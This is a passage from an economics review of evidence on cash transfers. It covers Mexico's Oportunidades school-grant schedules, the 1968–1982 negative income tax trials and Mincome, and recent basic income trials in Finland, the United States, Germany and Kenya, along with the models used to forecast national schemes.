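Like Todd and Wolpin, Attanasio and colleagues favoured moving money to older pupils. When they ended the primary grants in their model and spent the savings on secondary grants, the effect on enrolment almost doubled, even after an adjustment for wages. The gain in Todd and Wolpin's simulation was a quarter or less. The two studies measure different outcomes, but part of the gap probably comes from how they model siblings. Attanasio and colleagues' simpler model treats each child separately, so removing a younger child's grant cannot harm an older sibling.

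### Mexico tries it in the cities

From 2009, the programme, by then called Oportunidades, tested a similar schedule in urban areas. It ended primary grants for newly enrolled families and raised the grants for the next six grades by 22% to 40%, to try to keep the total cost the same. The schedule ran to grade 12 and differed somewhat from the one that came out best in either model. The setting also differed, since teenagers in cities face different jobs and wages from those in villages.

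Araujo, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *¿Se mejora la escolaridad con becas de mayor monto?* ("Do larger grants improve schooling?"), describe a randomized trial of the new schedule in two cities, Ecatepec and Puebla. New families received either the old schedule, the new one, or the new one plus payments for good marks. Attanasio and Espinosa analysed the results after 18 months, combining the two groups on the new schedule because nobody had properly explained the extra payments to the pupils. Enrolment rose by 5 to 7 points among girls in Ecatepec, with no effect on boys there or on either sex in Puebla. Primary enrolment did not change.

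Espinosa later analysed the groups separately and found some losses. Primary enrolment fell by 3 to 4 points in both cities. Enrolment also fell by 10 points among boys aged 16 to 18 in Ecatepec and by about 8 among boys aged 13 to 15 in Puebla. All of these losses disappeared when she grouped pupils by grade instead of age, so they may be artefacts of the method.

These results weigh against the forecast that the effect would almost double, which would have added about 5 percentage points to enrolment among village boys. They are easier to reconcile with Todd and Wolpin's smaller predicted gain. If the old schedule raised attendance by 10 points, increasing that effect by a quarter would add 2.5 points, which a trial in two cities could easily miss.

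Evidence from a wider rollout is more favourable. Officials introduced the new schedule in 263 of Mexico's 630 urban localities, and Araujo and colleagues compared pupils who joined the programme in grade 7 in 2008 and 2009 in localities with and without it. The larger grants raised the share who finished grade 12 by an estimated 9.2 percentage points for women and 8.6 for men. They suggest that the extra money mattered more because these pupils started secondary school during an economic crisis.

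However, officials did not choose these localities at random and seem to have picked them mainly for convenience. Recruitment also changed at the same time. In the localities with the new schedule, the number of new pupils in the study rose from 1,028 in 2008 to 9,816 in 2009, while elsewhere it fell from 7,127 to 1,931. The estimate may therefore partly reflect differences in who joined. The study also followed only pupils who had reached grade 7, so it could not show whether younger children suffered from losing their grants.

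The programme stopped enrolling families on the new schedule in 2014, before these findings appeared, because there was still no conclusive evidence that it worked. Families who had already joined under it kept their larger grants.

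## The negative income tax experiments of 1968 to 1982

Mexico tested one schedule of school grants, so economists needed a model to predict the effect of any other. Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States and Canada ran five trials of a negative income tax, a benefit that guarantees a minimum income and shrinks at a set rate as earnings rise. They gave families different versions of the benefit to estimate how people respond to each part of it. Economists then put these estimates into simulators to predict the effects of national plans. They compared a few plans chosen by hand and did not search for the best one.

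### The benefit and the trials

If G is the guarantee, t the withdrawal rate and Y the family's income, the benefit is G − tY until it reaches zero. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, give an example from the trial in Seattle and Denver, in 2013 dollars. A family with a guarantee of $22,200, a withdrawal rate of 50% and earnings of $10,000 receives a benefit of 22,200 − 0.5 × 10,000 = $17,200, so its total income is $27,200. The benefit runs out when earnings reach $44,400. If the family cut its earnings to $6,000, its income would fall by only $2,000, because the benefit would rise by $2,000.

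A negative income tax gives people two reasons to work less. They have more income, so they can afford more time off (the income effect), and they lose less income for each hour they take off (the substitution effect).

The four American trials appear below as described by Burtless, in *The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income*, a paper for a 1986 conference that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston co-sponsored:

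| Trial | Families | Guarantee (% of poverty line) | Withdrawal rate | Promised duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | 50 to 125 | 30% to 70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | 50 to 100 | 30% to 70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | 77 and 101 | 40% and 60% | 3 years |
| Seattle and Denver, 1970–82 | 4,800 | 92 to 135 | 50% and 70%, or falling with income from 70% or 80% | 3 years (71%), 5 years (25%), 20 years (4%) |

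The New Jersey trial enrolled only couples, and the Gary trial only black families, most of them headed by single mothers. Control families could still claim ordinary welfare, so each trial compared a negative income tax with whatever the state offered, which could change during the trial. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) recount that researchers chose New Jersey partly because unemployed fathers there could not get federally supported welfare. The state introduced a generous programme for them in January 1969, a few months after the first families enrolled.

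Canada's trial, Mincome, ran in Manitoba from 1974 to 1978. Hum and Simpson (1993) report in *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income* that it enrolled 1,187 families in Winnipeg, assigned them to plans at random, and offered a single plan to the whole town of Dauphin. The governments that paid for Mincome then lost interest, and nobody published a final report.

The researchers optimized only the assignment of families to plans. They used a formula designed to give the most precise estimates the budget allowed. Generous plans cost the most when the poorest families receive them, so the formula assigned those families to cheaper plans more often. It relied on a guess about how families would respond, which the trials were meant to measure. It also made assignment random only among families with similar incomes and other characteristics. Riddell and Riddell note that early studies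 did not always account for this properly.

### How much less people worked

Burtless reports these changes in annual hours of work, relative to the control group:

| Trial | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | −1% | −25% | – |
| Rural | −3% | −28% | – |
| Gary | −7% | +5% | −30% |
| Seattle and Denver | −9% | −18% | −14% |
| Weighted average | −7% | −17% | −17% |

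On average, husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year and wives 93 fewer. The wives' reduction was large in percentage terms partly because they worked few hours to begin with. Estimates from the smaller trials were often statistically insignificant, but almost all of those from Seattle and Denver were significant.

Most people who worked less did so by spending longer between jobs rather than by working fewer hours a week. Moffitt pointed out in *The negative income tax* (1981) that most men did not change how much they worked at all, so the average change for men reflects large changes by a few.

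Even a modest cut in hours can offset much of the added benefits. In Seattle and Denver, treated couples received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than control couples (in 1985 dollars), but their reported earnings fell by almost $1,800. Taxpayers therefore spent about $3 to raise these families' incomes by $1.

### From the trials to a national forecast

Comparing treated and control families gives a reliable estimate of the effects of the plans tested, but no government was likely to adopt those plans. The average plan in Seattle and Denver guaranteed about 115% of the poverty line, while welfare and food stamps in the median state came to 73% of the poverty line. Burtless observes that policymakers most need estimates for a realistic plan applied to the whole country, and that these estimates are the least reliable.

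Michael Keeley and colleagues produced such estimates with a structural model. Leaving out personal characteristics, it is

ΔH = a + b × Δw + c × ΔY,

where ΔH is the change in a person's hours, Δw is the change in take-home pay per hour, and ΔY is the change in after-tax income if hours stayed the same. The Seattle and Denver data supplied b (the substitution effect) and c (the income effect). The national simulation then worked as follows:

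1. Take a survey file that represents American households.
2. Calculate each household's taxes and benefits before and after the reform, using the rules of its state.
3. Work out Δw and ΔY for each worker, and use b and c to predict the change in hours.
4. Recalculate benefits at the new hours and add up the cost.

The trials greatly changed what such a simulator would predict. Suppose a plan halves a husband's take-home pay per hour and would raise his family's income by 20% if he kept his old hours. With the average responses from the trials (0.09% less work per 1% cut in pay and 0.11% less per 1% of extra income), the simulator would predict that he works about 7% less. With the averages from 26 earlier non-experimental studies (0.28% and 0.39%), it would predict 22% less. Robert Hall, a discussant at the conference, thought those studies had probably gone wrong because people who like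 working also tend to earn higher wages. Models of schooling estimated from children's wages have the same weakness.

The split between the two effects is less certain than their total. According to Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* (1986), another discussant, Orley Ashenfelter, objected that the split came from models and might reflect what their builders already believed. Consistent with this, Price and Song note that different withdrawal rates in Seattle and Denver did not appear to cause significantly different responses. An error in the split matters little for a plan like the ones tested, but it could badly distort forecasts for a plan with a much lower guarantee.

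Burtless compares two national simulations. One used the 1974 population and the estimates by Keeley and colleagues. The other used the 1975 population and estimates from the final report on Seattle and Denver. Costs are in billions of 1985 dollars a year, beyond what existing welfare and food stamps cost, and the changes in hours are for single mothers receiving the new benefit:

| Guarantee / withdrawal rate | Cost, first simulation | Cost, second simulation | Hours, first simulation | Hours, second simulation |
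|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of poverty line / 50% | 16.3 | 6.7 | −6.7% | +7.9% |
| 75% / 70% | 4.5 | −5.3 | −9.3% | +5.2% |
| 100% / 50% | 61.1 | 55.5 | −12.0% | −2.2% |
| 100% / 70% | 25.7 | 15.4 | −14.9% | −4.4% |

Under the cheaper plans, the simulations give different answers on whether single mothers would work more or less. Burtless attributes this mainly to different assumptions about the welfare benefits that the new plan would replace, and doubts that the different estimates of b and c explain it. If existing benefits are generous, a negative income tax makes many single mothers poorer, and they work more. A larger trial would not have settled the question, because the differences came from assumptions about conditions before the reform.

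The simulations also show how a trial among poor families can lead a government to choose the wrong plan. With a guarantee at the poverty line, the first simulation predicts that couples receiving the benefit work 10% less if the withdrawal rate is 50%, and 21% less if it is 70%. A government that looked only at recipients would choose 50%. But 39% of couples receive something at that rate, compared with 15% at 70%, so the total hours of all couples fall by 3.5% instead of 1.5%. The New Jersey and rural trials excluded families with incomes above 150% of the poverty line, so they left out many of the people who would qualify only at the lower rate.

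Other parts of the forecasts had no basis in the trials. Neither simulation included the taxes needed to pay for the plan. The trials also provided little evidence on how many eligible families would claim. Moffitt notes that take-up in existing programmes ranged from about 20% to 90%, but families in the trials received payments automatically if they reported their income each month.

President Carter's Program for Better Jobs and Income, proposed in 1977, went further beyond what the trials had tested. It offered public jobs to recipients who were expected to work and reduced benefits for those who refused, and none of the trials had done either. When the economists David Betson, David Greenberg and Richard Kasten simulated the plan, they could take the responses to cash benefits from the trials, but they had to rely on assumptions to forecast who would take the jobs.

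In a later simulation of a negative income tax, Betson, Greenberg and Kasten did include the taxpayers who would finance it. They predicted that national earnings would rise, because higher taxes would make taxpayers poorer and lead them to work more, and their extra earnings would exceed the earnings lost among recipients. This follows from the trial estimates, in which husbands' income effects are slightly larger than their substitution effects. But those estimates describe families who received money, most with low or moderate incomes, and none of the trials raised taxes on the better-off. The prediction may be right, but it depends on the agent model holding for people the trials did not study.

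### Why a three-year promise is misleading

Families knew when their payments would end. In *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments* (a 1971 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1973), Metcalf showed that a known end date distorts the income and substitution effects in opposite directions.

He divided a person's remaining life into N periods, each as long as the trial. If r is the real interest rate over one period, a permanent guarantee of G per period is worth

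G + G/(1 + r) + … + G/(1 + r)^(N−1) = G × (1 + R), where R = (1 − (1 + r)^(1−N))/r.

A guarantee that lasts one three-year period is worth only G, the amount guaranteed per period. At an interest rate of 10% a year, or 33.1% per period, ten more periods (30 years) add about 2.8G, so a permanent guarantee is worth about 3.8 times as much. If people spread a gain over the rest of their lives, partly by taking more time off, the trial shows only about a quarter of the permanent income effect.

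The substitution effect measured in a temporary trial is too large because workers give up less pay for time off during the trial than they will afterward. Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour and keeps $5 of it during the trial. An hour off costs the worker $5 now but will cost $10 once the trial ends, which is a reason to take a long break now instead of later as planned. Under a permanent plan, an hour off would always cost $5, so the worker would have no reason to move the break forward.

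Under simplifying assumptions about people's tastes, Metcalf found that the trial overstates the permanent substitution effect by a proportion m × k. Here m is the share of a temporary gain that the family saves, and k is the value of the extra time off the family takes for each extra dollar it spends on goods. If people spread their consumption evenly over their lives, m equals R/(1 + R), which is 0.74 in the example. If k is 0.5, the trial overstates the effect by 37%.

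The two errors can be combined. Let X be the reduction in work from the permanent income effect and Y the reduction from the permanent substitution effect. The trial misses mX of the first and adds mkY to the second, so

permanent reduction − trial reduction = m × (X − kY).

The trial therefore understates the permanent reduction when X is larger than kY, which is likely when the guarantee is generous and the withdrawal rate is low. It may overstate the reduction when the guarantee is low and the withdrawal rate is high. Because the direction of the error depends on the plan, a government cannot correct every trial by the same percentage.

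The theory also assumes that people can borrow, save and choose their hours freely, which poor families often cannot do.

### Three years against five

In *Interpreting the Results of Short-Duration Income-Maintenance Experiments*, Metcalf and Cain (1972) proposed measuring these errors by promising some families at the start that their payments would last longer. The trial in Seattle and Denver did this. Husbands promised five years of payments reduced their hours by as much as 13%, compared with about 7% in the second year for those promised three years. Part of this gap arose because people adjusted slowly, but couples promised five years also responded substantially more than those promised three at the same point in time.

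Burtless and Greenberg found evidence of the opposite error. People promised three years of the program responded more strongly to the withdrawal rate than people promised five, as Metcalf's theory predicts. After considering these errors and under-reported earnings, Burtless concluded that the trials probably understated the long-run effect of a modest plan by no more than a third.

The original gap between the groups was too large to fit the theory. Five years of payments are worth about 1.5 times as much as three years at an interest rate of 10%, and 1.67 times as much with no discounting. The income effect should therefore be at most 1.67 times as large in the five-year group, and the exaggerated substitution effect should be smaller, so the total response should not double.

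Stephens (2007), in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences in the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance Experiments?*, found a likely reason for the gap between the three-year and five-year groups. The trial also tested job training, and about 60% of households took part in that component. The original analysis relied on strong assumptions about how training affected work in order to estimate the other effects more precisely. When Stephens relaxed them, the gap for men fell by more than half and became statistically insignificant, and the gap for women almost vanished. His results mostly agree with the standard theory of how people plan work over their lives.

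The five-year group was probably too small to measure the modest gap the theory predicts, and five years is still far from permanent. In the example above, a permanent guarantee is worth 3.8 times as much as a three-year one, and a five-year guarantee is worth 1.5 times as much, so the two extra years make up less than a fifth of the difference in value between a three-year guarantee and a permanent one. A basic income trial in Kenya later compared payments over much longer and shorter periods.

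Temporary payments can also affect people long after they end. Price and Song matched about half of the Seattle and Denver participants from families with at least two children to government records. After the trial, treated adults earned an average of $1,800 a year less than controls, in 2013 dollars, mostly because they earned less between the ages of 50 and 60. The trial's researchers had no sign of this because earnings did not differ significantly in the first two years after it ended. Some participants may have saved part of the money and retired earlier, as a theory of lifetime planning suggests. But lifetime earnings fell by about $3 for every extra dollar of benefits, which is too much for savings alone to explain.

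### Hidden earnings and families who left

Treated families received more money if they reported lower earnings, so they had an incentive to underreport that control families lacked. Researchers could check for underreporting because employers separately reported wages to the unemployment insurance system. In Gary, the whole reduction in earnings disappeared when they used these records. Moffitt puts the corrected reduction in work among single mothers there at about 9%, instead of 28%. In Seattle and Denver, the reduction in wives' earnings nearly disappeared, while the figures for husbands and single mothers changed little.

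Burtless argues that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as a real reduction in work. This is true of the trial's budget, but Ashenfelter pointed out that a national programme might check wages against government records. Under-reporting is therefore part of the delivery gap, because it depends on who runs the scheme and how they check claims. An economist who treats it as a preference for leisure builds into the agent model a response that better administration could remove.

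Many families also left before the trials ended, including 28% in New Jersey and 36% in Winnipeg. Families with more to gain from their plan had more reason to stay, so those who remained in the treated and control groups might no longer be comparable. Riddell and Riddell therefore checked whether leavers had differed from stayers before the trial began. They found no significant differences in work in Denver or Winnipeg, but some evidence of a problem for men's hours in New Jersey. They attributed earlier signs of biased attrition in the combined Seattle and Denver data to Seattle.

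### Where random assignment failed

Families hid earnings or left after the trials started, but recent studies point to a more basic fault. In two cities, treated and control families already differed before the payments began. In Seattle, Price and Song found that treated adults had been earning about $1,400 a year less than controls, when average earnings were $15,000. In Denver, the difference was $63, which could easily have arisen by chance.

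The timing of enrolment may explain this. Seattle's control families all entered in December 1970, but half of the treated families entered between August and October 1971. In between, Boeing's collapse pushed local unemployment to 14%. In Gary, the steel industry began laying off thousands of workers in June 1971, and the share of families who enrolled after that date differed between the two groups. Price and Song mention refusals by selected families as another possible cause in Seattle. Whatever the cause, a simple comparison in these cities mixes the effect of the benefit with differences that already existed.

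Correcting the fault changes the conclusion for single mothers. In *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, the working paper behind a 2024 article, Riddell and Riddell (2021) found no credible evidence that American single mothers worked less under the benefit. In Denver, those who had been working cut their hours by about 10%, while those who had been on welfare increased theirs by about 35%. In Manitoba, treated single mothers worked about 34% more than before the trial, relative to controls.

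Economic theory can explain the increases. Manitoba's welfare system took away roughly a dollar of benefits for each dollar earned above a small allowance, and the official American withdrawal rate was 67%. A benefit with a lower withdrawal rate therefore made work pay better for people on welfare, but less for those who had received nothing. The old average of −17% combined these opposite responses, so a simulator that applied it to everyone would have predicted a change in the wrong direction for mothers on welfare.

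For couples, the new estimates go the other way. Riddell and Riddell (in the 2025 paper) set aside Gary and Seattle and obtained these results:

| Trial | Wives' hours | Wives' employment | Husbands' hours | Husbands' employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −21% | −22% | −10% | −6% |
| Winnipeg | −26% | −17% | −8% | −5% |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −36% | −32% | not significant | not significant |

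The New Jersey estimate for wives is larger than the original one because the original analysis used only about half of the families and the middle two of the three years. For Winnipeg, Riddell and Riddell digitized archived paper records, which enlarged the sample of couples by 65%. Hum and Simpson had reported reductions there of 1% for men and 3% for wives, figures that campaigners for a basic income often cited. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce these figures and found that the sample sizes did not match the trial's documents.

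The new figures also warrant some caution because they rely on the hours and jobs that families reported, and in Seattle and Denver, under-reporting had distorted the wives' results most. Even so, the similarity between the Denver and Winnipeg results is good evidence of a real response, and it makes it hard to defend the older view that only one trial had found a clear effect.

The failure in Seattle also helps explain a finding that damaged the reputation of guaranteed incomes. Researchers reported in 1983 that the Seattle and Denver payments had raised breakup rates by 40% to 60% among both black and white couples. At the 1986 conference, Glen Cain presented a reanalysis of five years of data and reported only small and inconsistent effects for couples with children. Riddell and Riddell now trace the original result entirely to Seattle and find no increase in Denver or Manitoba.

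### A whole town in Manitoba

In Winnipeg and the American cities, treated families were too few to change local wages or employers' hiring. In Dauphin, every low-income family could enrol. If many people there worked less at once, employers might have raised wages or hired from outside the town. Attitudes to living on benefits might also have changed when many neighbours received them. Dauphin was the only site in the five trials where researchers could look for such general-equilibrium and community effects.

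Data from one town cannot show whether the benefit caused the changes there. A bad harvest or a new factory would affect all of Dauphin's residents, and there is no second treated town to help separate the effects of such local events from those of the benefit. Suppose that the difference in employment rates between similar towns typically changes by 2 percentage points over three years (an invented figure). Even with perfect records for every resident and many comparison towns, the estimate for Dauphin would have a standard error of about 2 points. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, only an effect of 5.6 points or more would be reliably detectable. Researchers could estimate the effect of Mexico's school grants on local wages because the trial covered 506 villages.

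Comparing Dauphin with Winnipeg does not solve the problem, because a small prairie town and a provincial capital differ in many ways besides the share of families treated. The data are also limited, because nobody has digitized the surveys of Dauphin's families. Calnitsky and Latner (2017) therefore used administrative records to study employment there, without a randomly chosen control group. Dauphin's families also knew that the payments were temporary, and the federal and provincial governments paid for them, so even this experiment did not test a permanent guarantee financed by the town's own taxes.

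## Basic income trials since 2017

A basic income is a regular payment that people keep whatever they earn and whether or not they look for work. The negative income tax trials mixed income and substitution effects, but when a basic income comes on top of what people already have, a trial measures only the income effect. No optimizer chose the payments in these four trials:

| Trial | Who received the money | Payment | Comparison group | Promised duration |
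|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, replacing a benefit | Other people on the same benefits | 2 years |
| OpenResearch, US, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | 2,000 people given $50 a month | 3 years |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month | Almost 1,600 people | 3 years |
| Kenya, from 2018 | All adults in 195 villages | About $0.75 a day, or a lump sum | 100 villages | 12 years, 2 years or a single payment |

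### Finland's unemployed

The Finnish government replaced the minimum unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a basic income of the same size. Recipients kept the money if they found a job, and they no longer had to search for one. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) calculate in *Removing Welfare Traps* that this lowered the participation tax rate for full-time work by 23 percentage points. That rate is the share of a new wage that a person loses in taxes and withdrawn benefits. For a job paying €2,000 a month, it fell from 66% to 43%, so taking the job left a recipient €1,140 a month better off instead of €680.

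Recipients did not work significantly more or fewer days in the first year. With 2,000 recipients and a far larger comparison group, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations (2.8/√2,000), so it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

The second year is harder to interpret because in January 2018 Finland began cutting the unemployment benefits of people who did too little paid work and spent too little time in training or other employment services. Looking for work on their own did not count. The reform affected more of the comparison group than of the recipients, whose basic income carried no conditions. Kela, the agency that ran the trial, found that recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group in roughly the second year. That difference understates the effect of the basic income if the threat of a cut pushed people in the comparison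 group into work, but overstates it if the threat pushed them into training courses that kept them from working. The New Jersey trial had the same problem when the state introduced a new welfare programme after families had enrolled.

VATT, the Finnish economic research institute where two of the researchers worked, adds in *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment* that the trial improved work incentives more than any realistic national policy could. The trial paid its 2,000 recipients without raising taxes, whereas a national scheme would need higher taxes, which would reduce the gain from working. The result is therefore strong evidence that a national basic income would not draw many unemployed people into jobs through better incentives, but it provides no evidence on whether people who already have jobs would leave them.

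### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The American trial included people with and without jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,000 people whose household incomes averaged $29,900, so $1,000 a month was an increase of about 40%. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, whereas many families had dropped out of the negative income tax trials.

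The January 2026 version of the paper gives these effects. The intervals are calculated from its standard errors:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, employer records and surveys combined | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Employed, employer records only | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Employed, surveys only | −2.3 points | −4.7 to +0.1 |
| Weekly hours, participant | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
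| Weekly hours, participant and partner | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Annual wages and salaries | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Annual household income as reported, without the payments | −$4,300 | −$6,300 to −$2,300 |

Vivalt and colleagues prefer adjusted estimates, in which the participant's income fell by $1,800 and the household's by $3,200, or 16 and 28 cents for each dollar received. Participants used most of the extra time for leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of participants' jobs and can rule out even a small one.

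Vivalt and colleagues' estimate of the fall in employment grew from 2.0 percentage points in July 2024 to 3.9 by September 2025. The surveys alone still show a fall of only 2.3 points, so much of the change seems to come from the employer records. In Gary, the reduction in earnings had instead disappeared when researchers used employer records, but OpenResearch's participants, unlike the families there, had no reason to hide their earnings. Employer records miss some contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

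Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did, so a study that followed only recipients would have missed about half of the reduction in work. Under a universal scheme the partner would also receive $1,000 a month, but the trial was not designed to include couples in which both partners were paid.

The researchers held the last main survey several months before the final payment, to avoid measuring how people prepared for the payments to end. The survey may still have captured some of this preparation, because recipients took more steps to look for work in the final year, and in some of the last quarters the gap in employment was no longer statistically significant. The effects had been growing before that, so a longer programme might have a larger effect than the three-year average, although a few noisy quarters are weak evidence of a turning point.

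The trial also gives evidence on the likely size of the duration bias described in the previous section. Recipients' net worth hardly changed, and their reported spending rose by $284 a month, probably an underestimate because surveys miss a lot of spending. If they had spread the temporary gain over the rest of their lives, they would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 more a month. People who treat each payment as money for that month will respond to a three-year programme much as they would to a permanent one. Metcalf's calculation that a three-year trial shows only a quarter of the permanent income effect is therefore probably too pessimistic for this group.

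### Too few Germans to rule out the American result

The German recipients used their money differently. They saved about a third of it, according to *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues. They also started out better off. The study focused on working people with net incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, according to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, one of the institutions involved.

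*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job and a small, statistically insignificant shift towards part-time work. It estimates that this shift would reduce government revenue by about 7.5% of the payment, or €90 a month per recipient. The paper's latest version (2026) gives the same figure. Vivalt and colleagues put the equivalent loss in the United States at about 4%.

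The lack of a significant effect is weaker evidence of no effect in Germany than in Finland because so few people received the money. The analysis by Bohmann and colleagues covers 107 recipients and almost 1,600 people in the comparison group, so a simple comparison has a standard error of √(1/107 + 1/1,580), or 0.10 standard deviations. If the true effect in Germany were the same size as the American fall in employment, also about 0.10 standard deviations, a trial like this would have had about a one in six chance of finding it significant. Using each person's data from before the payments would improve the odds, but probably not enough to distinguish no effect from the American result.

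### Twelve years against two in Kenya

J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes a trial in Kenya in which researchers randomly assigned 295 villages in two districts to four groups. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for twelve years, compared with the three or five years promised in the Seattle and Denver trial. Adults in 80 other villages received the same daily amount for two years, and those in 71 received a lump sum. The remaining 100 villages received nothing.

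After about two years, adults in the first two groups had received the same amount of money, roughly $550 each. The only difference between them was what they expected to receive later. In the notation used earlier, with s as the share treated in the village, the comparison estimates

E[Y(1, 1, twelve years) − Y(1, 1, two years)].

This is an anticipation effect on its own, and random assignment makes the estimate credible.

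Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, found that villages promised twelve years of payments had more businesses, with higher revenues and profits, mostly outside farming. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage jobs to self-employment. Counting only wage jobs would have made it look as if people were working less. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller economic effects, while the lump sums did at least as well as the long-term payments.

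The weak result for the two-year payments is surprising, because people who expect money to run out have more reason to save it, and savings could pay for a business. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be that some investments are too large to make bit by bit. Suppose that stocking a small shop costs $400 and that 20 neighbours form a savings club, in which each pays in $20 a month and one member takes the whole $400 (invented figures). The club needs everyone to keep paying for 20 months, including those who have already had their turn. People with twelve years of payments ahead can join at any time, but people with two years of payments can join only in the first few months, because later they will run out of money before the club finishes. People who receive a lump sum do not need the club.

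The comparison shows that the promise mattered, but it cannot show why, because several explanations would produce the same pattern. People may find it hard to keep cash at home without spending it, lenders may refuse small loans, or a guaranteed income may make it safer to risk a business failing. The lump-sum group also received its money earlier, so its businesses had more time to grow.

Because every adult in a village was paid, the effects on businesses combine what owners did with their own money and what their neighbours spent in the new shops. Neighbours who expect ten more years of income may be better customers, so the promise of that income could have helped a business even if its owner ignored it. A separate Kenyan study measured local spending and prices directly.

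Basic income recipients lost their extra income from new businesses during the pandemic, but they still reported less hunger, sickness and depression than people in the comparison villages (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*).

Judging from the Kenyan trial, a two-year pilot could make a permanent scheme look much worse for business than it would be. The size of the error would probably be different in countries where people have bank accounts and can borrow. Kenya's twelve-year payments are not permanent either, and nobody yet knows what will happen to the businesses there when the payments stop.

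### The missing taxes

In all four trials the money came from outside the group that received it. Donors funded the trials in Germany and Kenya and most of the American programme, while Finland's taxpayers funded payments to 2,000 people at negligible expense to each taxpayer. Paying everyone would cost far more. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or half of the federal budget.

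Taxes do more than reduce the size of the gain. Take an invented economy of two workers who earn $24,000 and $72,000. Each receives a basic income of $12,000, and an extra tax of 25% on earnings pays for it:

| | Lower earner | Higher earner |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| Extra tax | −$6,000 | −$18,000 |
| Net change | +$6,000 | −$6,000 |

If both workers respond as OpenResearch's participants did, by 16 cents for each dollar gained or lost, the lower earner earns $960 less and the higher earner $960 more, so the income effects cancel. The substitution effect remains, because both now keep 25 cents less of each extra dollar. OpenResearch's trial did not measure that effect. If the workers used to keep 80 cents and now keep 55, their take-home pay per hour has fallen by 31%. Total earnings then fall by about 3% using the average response from the negative income tax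 trials (0.09% less work for each 1% cut in pay), or about 9% using the average from the older non-experimental studies (0.28%). Lower earnings bring in less tax, so the rate would have to exceed 25%.

Income effects may not cancel exactly when money moves from richer people to poorer ones. Vivalt and colleagues note this possibility, having found that recipients with higher initial incomes cut their earnings more. On that evidence, taxing the better-off would increase their work by more than the payments would reduce the work of the poor. Betson, Greenberg and Kasten's simulation of a negative income tax had the same feature. But no participant in Vivalt's American trial started with a household income above three times the poverty line. The German team assumed the opposite about high earners and left them out because €1,200 a month would be less likely to change their behaviour, as they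 explain in UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview on a campaign group's website.

Full coverage would also change prices that the trials held fixed. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients' hourly wages fell by 13 cents, and they can rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. That result compares recipients with a control group in the same labour market. If millions of people worked a little less, employers might have to pay everyone more. Rents could rise too. Recipients spent $32 more a month on housing, and 1,000 people spread across 19 counties can get slightly better homes that way. If everyone spent more and builders added no homes, tenants would pay more for the homes they already have.

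### A model that includes the taxes and the children

Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, built a structural model of the United States to study what these trials leave out. People in the model choose their education, working hours and savings. Parents also decide how much to invest in their children's skills and how much money to give them. People can lose their work through bad luck, and they cannot borrow freely to get through it. In an earlier version of the paper, Fernández and Daruich estimated the model's steady state, the long-run position where the economy reproduces itself from one generation to the next, to match data on American households.

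Daruich and Fernández then introduced a basic income, and the taxes to pay for it, into their model. Their working paper reports that older people gain, while younger people and future generations suffer large losses. It finds a large overall loss of welfare under several ways of raising the money. Older people collect the payment but have few years of higher taxes left, while people not yet born face those taxes for their whole careers and may also grow up with fewer skills.

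Most of the damage comes from the higher taxes needed to fund the payment. When taxes take more of what a skilled worker earns, parents have less reason to invest in their children's skills. Children who learn less earn less as adults, so the tax rate must rise again to fund the same payment. For example, if average earnings are $48,000, a basic income of $12,000 requires a 25% tax. If the next generation earns 10% less, the tax must rise to 27.8%.

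To find out how much each link mattered, Daruich and Fernández compared their model with versions that matched the same observations but left out a link, such as parents' investment in skills. Without that link, much of the loss disappeared. This comparison helps locate the source of the loss. But if models with and without the link fit data on today's households equally well, those data cannot show how strongly parents would react to a new tax, and the size of the loss depends on that reaction.

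Trials can check some of a model's predictions through the method Todd and Wolpin used for Mexico's school grants. A researcher could give a few simulated households $1,000 a month for three years without changing their taxes, then compare their predicted hours, savings and spending on children with OpenResearch's results. A model that predicted households would save close to 90% of the money would fail.

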